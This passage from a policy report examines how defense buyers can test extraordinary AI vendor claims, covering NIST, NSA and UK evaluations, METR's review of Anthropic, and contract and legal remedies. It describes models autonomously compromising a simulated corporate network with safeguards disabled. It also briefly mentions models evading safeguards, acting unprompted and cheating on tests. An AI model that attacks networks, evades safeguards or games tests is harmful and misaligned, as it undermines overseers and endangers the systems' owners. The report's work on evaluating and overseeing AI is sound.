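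In one set of trials, staff went to secret locations and later rated the viewers' descriptions of them. They found some of the information accurate, but all said they would have rated it lower if they had not already known the site. Hyman calls this subjective validation. He describes an earlier experiment in which a professor matched descriptions to places and found the matches uncanny, though nearly all of them were wrong. Hyman's remedy was to give the raters a false target half the time. If they found the descriptions as convincing for the false targets as for the real ones, the viewers had contributed nothing.

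Users were still willing to keep using the service, mainly because it was free and their problems were very hard. Most would not pay for it from their own budgets. A vendor's list of agencies that have tried a product, or want to keep trying it, is therefore poor evidence that the product works.

Mumford and colleagues recommended ending the programme because even a real psychic ability, in this form, would have been no use to intelligence officers. They did not settle whether the ability existed. They also interviewed only recent participants, so a believer could object that they missed the famous successes of the 1970s, when a viewer supposedly named code words from a secret site. But those stories are hard to check decades later, and the admissions about altered reports make them less convincing.

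### What carries over to general-purpose AI

In all four programs, someone other than the claimant chose the question and the standard for answering it. A buyer can choose both for any AI product. NIST and DARPA also let developers return with better technology, which makes it less harmful to reject a claim that is false today but may be true next year.

NIST's method of testing on hidden data can also be used for general-purpose AI, but these systems are harder to test than face recognition. Every face has one correct identity, so a computer can mark millions of answers, and the photographs stay secret because the software runs at NIST. An assistant that writes intelligence assessments needs human graders, and if the vendor hosts it, testing reveals the questions to the vendor. In 2026 NIST set up a platform for evaluating AI, but the platform will not be able to express general ability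 as two error rates, as NIST can for face recognition.

Forecasting suits AI better because nobody can leak the answer to a question about next month, a computer can score the forecasts, and the questions can cover almost any subject. An office could give its analysts and a new product the same 200 questions and compare their Brier scores. It would need to stop the product from copying the odds on public prediction markets, or include those odds in the comparison. The results take months to arrive, though, and forecasting is only one of the skills an AGI would need.

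DARPA's staged payments would work for a vendor that promises a breakthrough by a future date. The expert review would be less reliable than it is for quantum computers, because physicists can estimate how many parts a quantum computer needs and how often each may fail, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI design will be able to do. That is why DARPA is still paying for research on the subject. If a vendor says that its AGI is finished, the buyer should test the product instead of reviewing the plans.

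AI procurement offices could use opposing reviewers in almost the same way. An office could ask one expert who believes the vendor and one who doesn't to read the same test results, write down where they agree, and name the next test that would change their minds. Judging whether a claim is true separately from whether the technology is useful is also worth copying, but it will lead to a different kind of decision. The government could end the remote viewing program without deciding whether psychic powers exist, because remote viewing had helped nobody, whereas an AI assistant may be worth buying even if it is not AGI.

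## What AI evaluation bodies can add

Testing general-purpose models is difficult, but several organizations now do it regularly, and a buyer may be able to use their results or borrow their methods. The organizations differ in how much of a model they can examine, who pays them, and whether they may publish their findings.

### Who can test a model

An American official would probably start with CAISI, which is part of NIST. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

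In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as supporting AI adoption across the American economy, encouraging adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing a product for a government buyer might count as supporting secure deployment, but the list doesn't commit CAISI to providing that service.

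It is unclear whether CAISI may still publish its assessments. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) cites June news reports that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models. Official documents do not settle the question, since NIST's list of focus areas is older than the reported request and the executive order that Hickok criticizes does not mention CAISI. In August NIST's website still had an old item about joint work by CAISI and its British counterpart, but that does not show that CAISI may publish new ones. This uncertainty matters less to a government buyer than to the public, because a ban on public reports would not obviously stop CAISI from sending a result to another agency. An office should therefore ask for unpublished assessments too.

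NIST's newest program, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), began in July 2026, and a different part of the institute runs it. The road map from NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits a private dataset and a task, and learns how top models perform on them. A developer submits a model and learns how it compares with others, without seeing the data. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that includes the uncertainty in each score.

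A procurement office could join AITE as a data provider. Before writing a solicitation, it might submit a few hundred radio transcripts with correct summaries to see how well several models summarize them. It may have to wait, though. AITE started with results from a single model on three tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes these as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually intends to run hundreds of tests and to protect sensitive but unclassified government data. The road map gives no dates for this and does not mention classified data.

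Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. An executive order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a new testing role. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are run by universities or nonprofits and work mainly for government sponsors. Among private evaluators, METR measures what models can do and reviews developers' statements about risk, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior, and Epoch AI compares models across many benchmarks.

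| Evaluator | Access to models | Clearance | Funding | Power to publish | Knowledge of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Early access, by agreement with some developers | Published work is unclassified | Federal budget | Unclear since June 2026 | Some, mainly on security |
| AITE | Models that developers submit | No stated plan for classified data | Federal budget | Public leaderboard | Only what data providers supply |
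| NSA | Up to 30 days of early access, if the developer agrees | Full | Federal budget | Classified benchmark | Deep in cyber and signals intelligence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early access to some models | British, not American | British government | Publishes results | Some, with help from Britain's cyber agency |
| Federally funded research centers | Whatever the sponsor or vendor provides | Secure facilities and cleared staff | Federal contracts | Usually needs the sponsor's consent | Often deep |
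| METR | Internal data at Anthropic, early access to some other models | A buyer must check | Donations, plus free use of models | Yes, but a developer may redact | Little |
| Apollo Research and Epoch AI | Public models and some early access | A buyer must check | Mixed, so a buyer should ask about developers' payments | Yes, within any agreement with the developer | Little |

### The NSA's classified benchmark

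The president signed Executive Order 14409 three days before NSPM-11. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, which would include finding and exploiting software flaws. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it.

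Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorize any licensing requirement. Developers may still feel some pressure to cooperate, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

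The NSA's designation would mean only that the model is unusually good at cyber operations, though a vendor might present it as an endorsement. The same model could translate badly or invent sources. The lack of a designation is even less informative, because the developer may never have submitted the model. An official with the right clearance should ask for the NSA's test scores and testing conditions.

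There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Hickok acknowledges that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. It also keeps the tasks out of developers' training data. But Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role, so outsiders cannot tell how the agencies set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The agencies could answer much of this objection without revealing any tasks by publishing the number of tasks, the reasoning behind the threshold, and how much a model's score varies when they repeat the test.

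The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the NSA both helping to set the standard and deciding who meets it, because nobody outside the agency can then catch its mistakes. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors. Liu's candidates include parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services.

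Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work, which keeps them from relying on developers' money. But they do rely on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A center would have little reason to favor a vendor but some reason to avoid embarrassing the agency whose test it was checking. It would be more independent if it also reported to someone outside the department, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

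The proposal covers only the order's cyber tests, but the idea behind it would suit other purchases. A program office that already works with one of these centers could ask it to write the held-out tasks for an AI product or to grade the answers.

### The UK institute's network tests

Britain's institute has been much more open about its own cyber tests. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In earlier tests the institute had planted a weak route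 for the models to find, but this time it planted none, so the models had to find their own.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. Much of the press coverage led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A buyer should plan around the median time and cost, which were roughly three times as high. Twelve successes in a row are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%.

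The institute disclosed a mistake in the set-up. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models started with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The results show that the two Astra models can take over this network from the inside, but not whether they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

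A buyer can allow for the institute's error because the institute admitted it. The NSA's benchmark could contain a similar error, and an office that saw only the final designation could not tell.

Other conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. It had no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks, so an attacker had fewer ways in but less to search. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the testers had disabled the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking.

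### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest recent assessment covered a company rather than a single model. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

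METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

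All of these figures are above 1, so even a reader who doubts METR's judgment has reason to think progress sped up. The published numbers are weaker evidence for the estimate of "about twice". METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration is even harder to check, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

Readers cannot check more because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the missing evidence. Readers therefore know roughly what they are taking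 on trust. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR could not insist on the check because it was working with the company's permission. DARPA is in a stronger position with the companies in its quantum program because it is paying them.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report still gave METR useful information. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could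 easily have taken it to mean a speed-up well below 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a procurement officer could use

Suppose a Defense Department office wants an AI agent that attacks the office's own networks to find their weaknesses. A vendor offers one built on GPT-6.2 Astra and says it can take over a hardened network without human help. The claim would have been extraordinary at the start of 2026. Until April, no model had taken over even the UK institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, the institute had seen two models take over a much harder one, so the office should now consider the claim much more likely to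 be true, even before testing it.

The office can then focus its own testing on what the institute did not cover, namely whether the agent can break in from outside and whether the office's security staff would notice. It also needs to know which version of the model the vendor uses. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and restricts a more permissive version to approved security users, whose activity it monitors. An agent built on the ordinary version might refuse to carry out the attacks the office is paying for. One built on the permissive version might be unsuitable for a secret network if OpenAI has to monitor its use.

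An outside evaluator can also show where a model's tested abilities end. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on hacking challenges that used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, but the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges. If a vendor claims that a product built on the same model can do Elite-level work, the office has good reason to ask for proof. It should look at the challenges themselves as well as their labels, since the model did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

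Such a limit applies only to the conditions of the test. The UK institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. The product may also be more capable than the model inside it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because the tools and software around it add to what it can do. Booz Allen is a defense contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, but its point is sound. The best independent score is therefore roughly the most that anyone has shown, and a vendor can beat it by passing a fair test.

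Evaluation bodies can supply tests as well as results. The UK institute expects to try other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would let buyers compare vendors on the same network. NIST has drafted a method for organizations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage process for designing assessments around an organization's objectives. NIST sought comments on the draft from procurement specialists, among others. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act also provides for reusing other agencies' assessments, so an office might not have to repeat a test that another has already run.

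A reusable test becomes less useful once every good product passes it. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, so success on that test no longer distinguishes them. However, GPT-6.2 Astra took less than half as much time as the other and cost less than half as much. An office that inherits an old test should therefore record each product's time and cost as well as whether it passes.

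The third service is a second opinion on a vendor's own report, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how it can work. For a February 2026 report, METR received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It considered a survey Anthropic had relied on weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

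A procurement officer could commission the same kind of review for a claimed error rate, such as Primer's 0.3%. The review might take a few days and could save the office from running a large test of a badly defined claim.

None of these bodies can certify that a product suits a particular mission. METR doesn't know what a commander needs in a morning summary, and the NSA's skill in cyber operations would not help it judge software that orders spare parts. The buyer's staff have that knowledge, so they have to choose realistic tasks and watch real users do them. An evaluation body can help design this operational test, but its general results can't replace the test.

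### Independence, delay and cost

The people who check a vendor may be too close to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, because it lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared center that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

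The objection is serious, but METR's findings count against the strongest version of it. An evaluator that Anthropic had captured would hardly have said that one of the company's reports failed to support its conclusion, or disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from METR's published assessment. METR also disclosed that a member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. However, readers cannot see any criticism that METR may have held back, and METR admits that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies.

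Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. That arrangement lets METR observe the company closely, but Anthropic can end it. A buyer could give an evaluator a more secure position by hiring it directly and making the vendor's cooperation a condition of the purchase, so that the vendor would lose the sale if it shut the evaluator out.

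Government evaluators have interests too. CAISI's focus areas include promoting American AI, so a buyer might give slightly less weight to its praise of an American product or its criticism of a Chinese one. The NSA may want to use a model it is evaluating. Two evaluators with different interests give better evidence than one, as long as they do not simply repeat each other's test.

Delay depends mostly on how much preparation the evaluator has done. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, long enough for a developer to release a new model. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, because it had built the network beforehand. A buyer in a hurry should therefore look for a body with a suitable test ready. If no such test exists, the evaluator can start preparing one while the office writes its solicitation.

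Most of the cost of an outside evaluation is staff time. Twelve attacks on Zero Energy at the median price would use about $2,000 worth of GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Liu considers the cost of outside assessors manageable because the research centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. But those staff may not be available. The Congressional Research Service also says it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for the classified benchmark. An outside evaluation costing several hundred thousand dollars makes sense for a system that will recommend targets, but not for a $50,000 subscription. For a small purchase, an officer can read the published results on the underlying model and spend a day testing the product on the office's own work.

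Skilled evaluators are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. The Pentagon's AI office has had trouble filling posts, so buyers will probably have to share outside experts for some time. A buying office's own analysts can do most of the grading. It can make better use of the experts by asking for help with what its staff find hardest, such as checking whether the test tasks have leaked or whether an agent cheated.

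Sharing secrets with an evaluator creates another risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Government systems are also targets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the executive order will concentrate sensitive details about models in those systems. As in red-team testing, evaluators without clearances should therefore work with invented files.

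## Contract terms that make a claim enforceable

A buyer may have to pay for a product that fails its test unless the contract makes payment depend on the result. A claim that appears only in a brochure does not do this, because courts normally enforce the documents that both sides signed and anything those documents attach or cite. Courts also tend to dismiss words like "revolutionary" as sales talk. The buyer therefore has to write the claim into the contract in terms that a test can disprove. For example, "near-zero hallucinations" might become "no more than 1% of summaries contain a statement that the cited source does not support."

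Vendors seldom volunteer a performance claim specific enough to test. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a 23-question form that many American state and local governments ask vendors to complete. Vendors explained what their products were for much better than how well they performed. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Other vendors reported figures such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test data. None reported a result on a public dataset.

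Interviews with 19 vendors and officials help explain the gaps. The coalition of governments behind the form publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry, so vendors treat their answers partly as advertising. They also fear that competitors will get their methods through public-records requests. Many vendors build on another company's model and have never seen its training data.

A defense buyer can remove some of these obstacles by taking the answers in confidence. It can also ask the vendor to sign them as part of the contract. A vendor that can't support an answer will then have a reason to correct or withdraw it before the award. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the form to start a conversation and rely on audits, pilots or tests for the evaluation.

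### A sample clause

Suppose an intelligence office is buying software that summarizes reports. A short clause might read:

> The Contractor warrants that, for 12 months after acceptance, no more than 1% of the summaries that version 4.2 writes from the Government's reports will contain a statement that the cited source does not support. Before acceptance, the Government will grade summaries of 200 held-out reports under Attachment A, and will accept the software only if four or fewer fail. The Government will pay 60% of the price on installation and 40% on acceptance. The Contractor shall not change the model, instructions or settings without 30 days' notice and written approval. The Government may repeat the test at any time and share the results with any federal agency. If the software fails a test, the Contractor may repair it and take one retest on new reports within 30 days. If the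 software fails again, the Government may return it for a refund or keep it at the lower price in Attachment B.

The clause that states the claim specifies the model version, so the vendor can't rely on a score from a different model. It refers to the government's own reports, which rules out a test on clean news articles. It also counts errors per summary, so ten correct statements can't offset an invented one.

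**Acceptance.** With the retest, a product that fails 1% of the time has over a 99% chance of passing, and one that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance. Attachment A should define an error, name the graders and make this test the agreed measure of the 1% failure rate. Otherwise the two sides may argue over a few bad summaries.

**Payment.** The office can withhold money more easily than it can recover money it has already paid. Suppose the price is $1 million, the vendor spends $700,000, and the office could never recover the first payment. A vendor that knows its product fails 5% of the time would lose about $80,000 on average by bluffing. If the office paid 80% on installation, the same vendor would instead earn a profit of about $110,000 on average. A large holdback can also drive away a small company with an honest product, so the office might pay for some early work in stages.

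**Warranty.** Under the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. Without a warranty, an office that discovered a 3% error rate in the third month would have to argue that it was a hidden defect.

**Testing and sharing.** Some software licenses forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. If this clause takes priority over the license, the government can still share results internally.

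**Changes and retests.** Notice of a change gives the office time to prepare fresh tasks. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA) told GAO that repeated testing also helps them judge whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. But frequent testing makes an honest vendor more likely to fail by bad luck. With 12 tests in a year, a product with a true error rate of 1% has a 47% chance of failing at least one. Allowing a retest after each failure cuts the chance of failing both a test and its retest to about 3%.

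**Remedies.** The lower price lets the office keep a product that misses its target but is still useful.

### Three kinds of agreement

How much of this a buyer has to write depends on the type of agreement.

| | Ordinary contract | Commercial purchase | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to test | Standard inspection clauses | Standard clause, with more reliance on the vendor's own checks | Whatever the parties negotiate |
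| Warranty | Usually only if the buyer adds one | Product must be fit for the purpose the contract describes | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Changing the terms | Buyer can order some changes alone | Both sides must agree | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Ending the agreement | For default or for the government's convenience | For cause or for the government's convenience | Whatever the parties negotiate |
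| Where to put the test | Specification and inspection terms | Schedule of supplies and services | Definition of a successful prototype |

Commercial purchases matter most for AI because recent rule changes generally require agencies to buy commercial products when they can. In the long-standing version of the main commercial clause, 52.212-4, a software license takes precedence over both the standard warranty and the specification if they conflict, so a license that offers the product "as is" could override a passing score set in the specification. The schedule of supplies and services ranks first, so the test belongs there.

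An other transaction starts with almost no standard terms, so buyers have more freedom to write their own but less protection if they are careless. Their strongest leverage is the next award. Under section 4022 of Title 10, the Defense Department can move from a competitively awarded prototype to production without a new competition if the vendor completed the prototype successfully. If the office defines success in advance as passing the test, it is harder for anyone to declare a disappointing prototype a success later.

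#### Which version of the rules applies

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is partway through its first complete rewrite since the 1980s. In 2025 the council that maintains it began posting new text, which agencies adopted through "class deviations" (permissions to depart from the published rules). Formal rulemaking started in June 2026. By 25 September the council had issued eight of 12 proposed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The set covering commercial purchases was open for comment until 19 October.

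Under the FAR overhaul, Part 12 still covers commercial purchases, Part 46 quality assurance and Part 49 termination, as Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* shows. However, Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the council is considering moving every clause to Subpart 52.4, so clause numbers would begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2. GovWin IQ's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2025) reports that the rewrite of Part 12 also removes 40 clauses and provisions from commercial purchases.

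Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* points out that a vendor may hold contracts under the original FAR, the deviation text and eventually the final rules. A contract should cite each clause by number, title and date, and the buyer should check the text before assuming that a protection from an earlier purchase still applies.

### Thirteen purchases and few written lessons

GAO's April 2026 audit examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies through 44 contracts and agreements. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it does not represent all federal purchases. Still, officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after an award. Some also discovered too late that their contracts lacked a term they needed. For instance, FEMA could not share its damage-assessment model's outputs with federal and state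 partners because it had not obtained the data rights to do so.

Some buyers did refuse to pay. The Army turned down proposed license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software in its XM-30 combat vehicle. The fees would have totaled more than $500 million annually. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

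Veterans Affairs did not record any lessons from that decision, although it had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. FEMA did not record the weaknesses its officials had found in the damage model, and then kept the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the tool. None of the four agencies' policies required staff to record such lessons, even though the White House budget office wants agencies to share them, along with standard contract language, through a repository that GSA runs.

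All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change this. Officials said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI and would welcome terms another agency had already vetted. A good entry in the repository would include the clause, any dispute over its wording, and the test result. For a classified purchase, the clause alone might be safe to share.

### Changes, shutdowns and incident reports

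A vendor that can alter a product after testing can make the test results invalid. White House memorandum NSPM-11 therefore directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The approval condition could be read as applying only to modifications, in which case no vendor could be allowed the ability to block, disable or degrade such a system, even with approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet, applies the condition to disabling and degrading as well.

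The memorandum is about what a vendor is *able* to do, and a vendor that promises not to do something may still be able to do it. An office can come closer to the memorandum's aim by running a fingerprinted copy of the model on its own machines. If the vendor hosts the model, the office might negotiate a dedicated copy, a guaranteed period of access to the old version and a right to switch back.

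Under a strict approval rule, a vendor that finds a dangerous security flaw may have to wait for a signature before fixing it. The contract could name an official who must answer within 24 hours. It could also allow an emergency fix if the vendor reports the fix at once and the office can reverse it. The office would then rerun a short version of the acceptance test.

The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with its policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year for purposes including testing and evaluation.

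A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more to report problems (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted. They would report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the issue was material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

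The bill was still a proposal in October 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January. It covers security and conduct, so a vendor could comply fully while its product missed every accuracy target. The $100 million threshold would also exclude many of the smaller companies that make extraordinary claims. An office can write the same deadlines into a smaller contract without waiting for a law, and can also require the vendor to report any internal test that contradicts the warranted figure.

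### When a false claim breaks the law

A vendor that misses a target has usually only breached the contract, and the contract's remedies apply. The False Claims Act applies when a company knowingly uses a falsehood to get government money. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. A lie that wins a contract can make the later invoices false claims, even if the lie appeared in a brochure rather than a request for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds, which matters because a vendor's engineers may be the only people who have seen its internal test scores.

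The first difficulty is proving knowledge. The act covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the company itself believed. If a vendor promises an error rate of 0.3% and the office measures 3%, the vendor may have believed its figure because it tested on easier documents, counted errors per statement or trusted a careless engineer. An internal email that reported 3% before the sale would be far stronger evidence than the office's result. A buyer can make such evidence easier to find by requiring the vendor to deliver its full test records with the claim.

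The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay. In *Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding. If the government knows that a vendor has violated a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The Air Force ran this risk when it bought from Dennis Montgomery's company, because the contracting officer already knew that other agencies were skeptical. It helps if the contract makes a passing test score an express condition of payment, though the Court said that such a label does not settle whether a requirement is material. An office that has to keep using a failed product should withhold some of the money, or at least record its objection and its reasons for paying.

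In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the act. The case concerned cybersecurity rather than AI, but it shows what evidence makes a case strong. MORSECORP had given the Defense Department a security score of 104, close to the maximum of 110. A consultant later told the company that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the record for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena. The government therefore had the score the company reported, the score that contradicted it, and the date the company learned of the discrepancy.

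Well-known actions over exaggerated AI claims have relied on consumer-protection law instead:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado in 2025 over a detector of AI-written text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, and the FTC said independent testing had found 53% on general content.
- The FTC's 2024 settlement with Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, let some schools cancel their contracts.
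- Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software's severe hallucination rate was below 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company knew its claim was false, which makes these cases easier to bring. But they mostly led to corrected advertising or canceled contracts rather than large recoveries. Each vendor was easier to challenge because it had claimed a specific number, so enforcement may push some vendors back toward vague language. This gives buyers another reason to require a number in the contract, where a holdback can work within weeks without proof of what the vendor knew.

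### When a vendor says its model is not good enough

Extraordinary claims usually overstate what a product can do, but a vendor may also tell a buyer that its model is unfit for the buyer's intended use. Anthropic sought assurances that the Defense Department would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

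The department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. It argues that the government decides which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier able to influence a model during those operations is a danger. Vincent reports that in May the department signed agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many observers see NSPM-11's termination rule as a response to this dispute.

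In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

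None of these rulings settles whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to select targets. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is about what a government should do, so no test could resolve it. Its statement about weapons is partly a factual claim, and it deserves some weight because the company knows its models well and put sales at risk by making it. But a vendor could also call its model unreliable for a particular use because it dislikes that use.

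A buyer can test the vendor's warning in simulation once it decides what failure rate it would tolerate. Suppose the limit is one wrong target in 1,000 engagements. If the model's true rate is 2%, it has a 91% chance of making at least two errors in 200 simulated engagements. A model that met the limit would have less than a 2% chance of making that many. Two errors would strongly support the warning. A run with no errors would not refute it, because showing that the model meets the limit would take about 3,000 error-free engagements.

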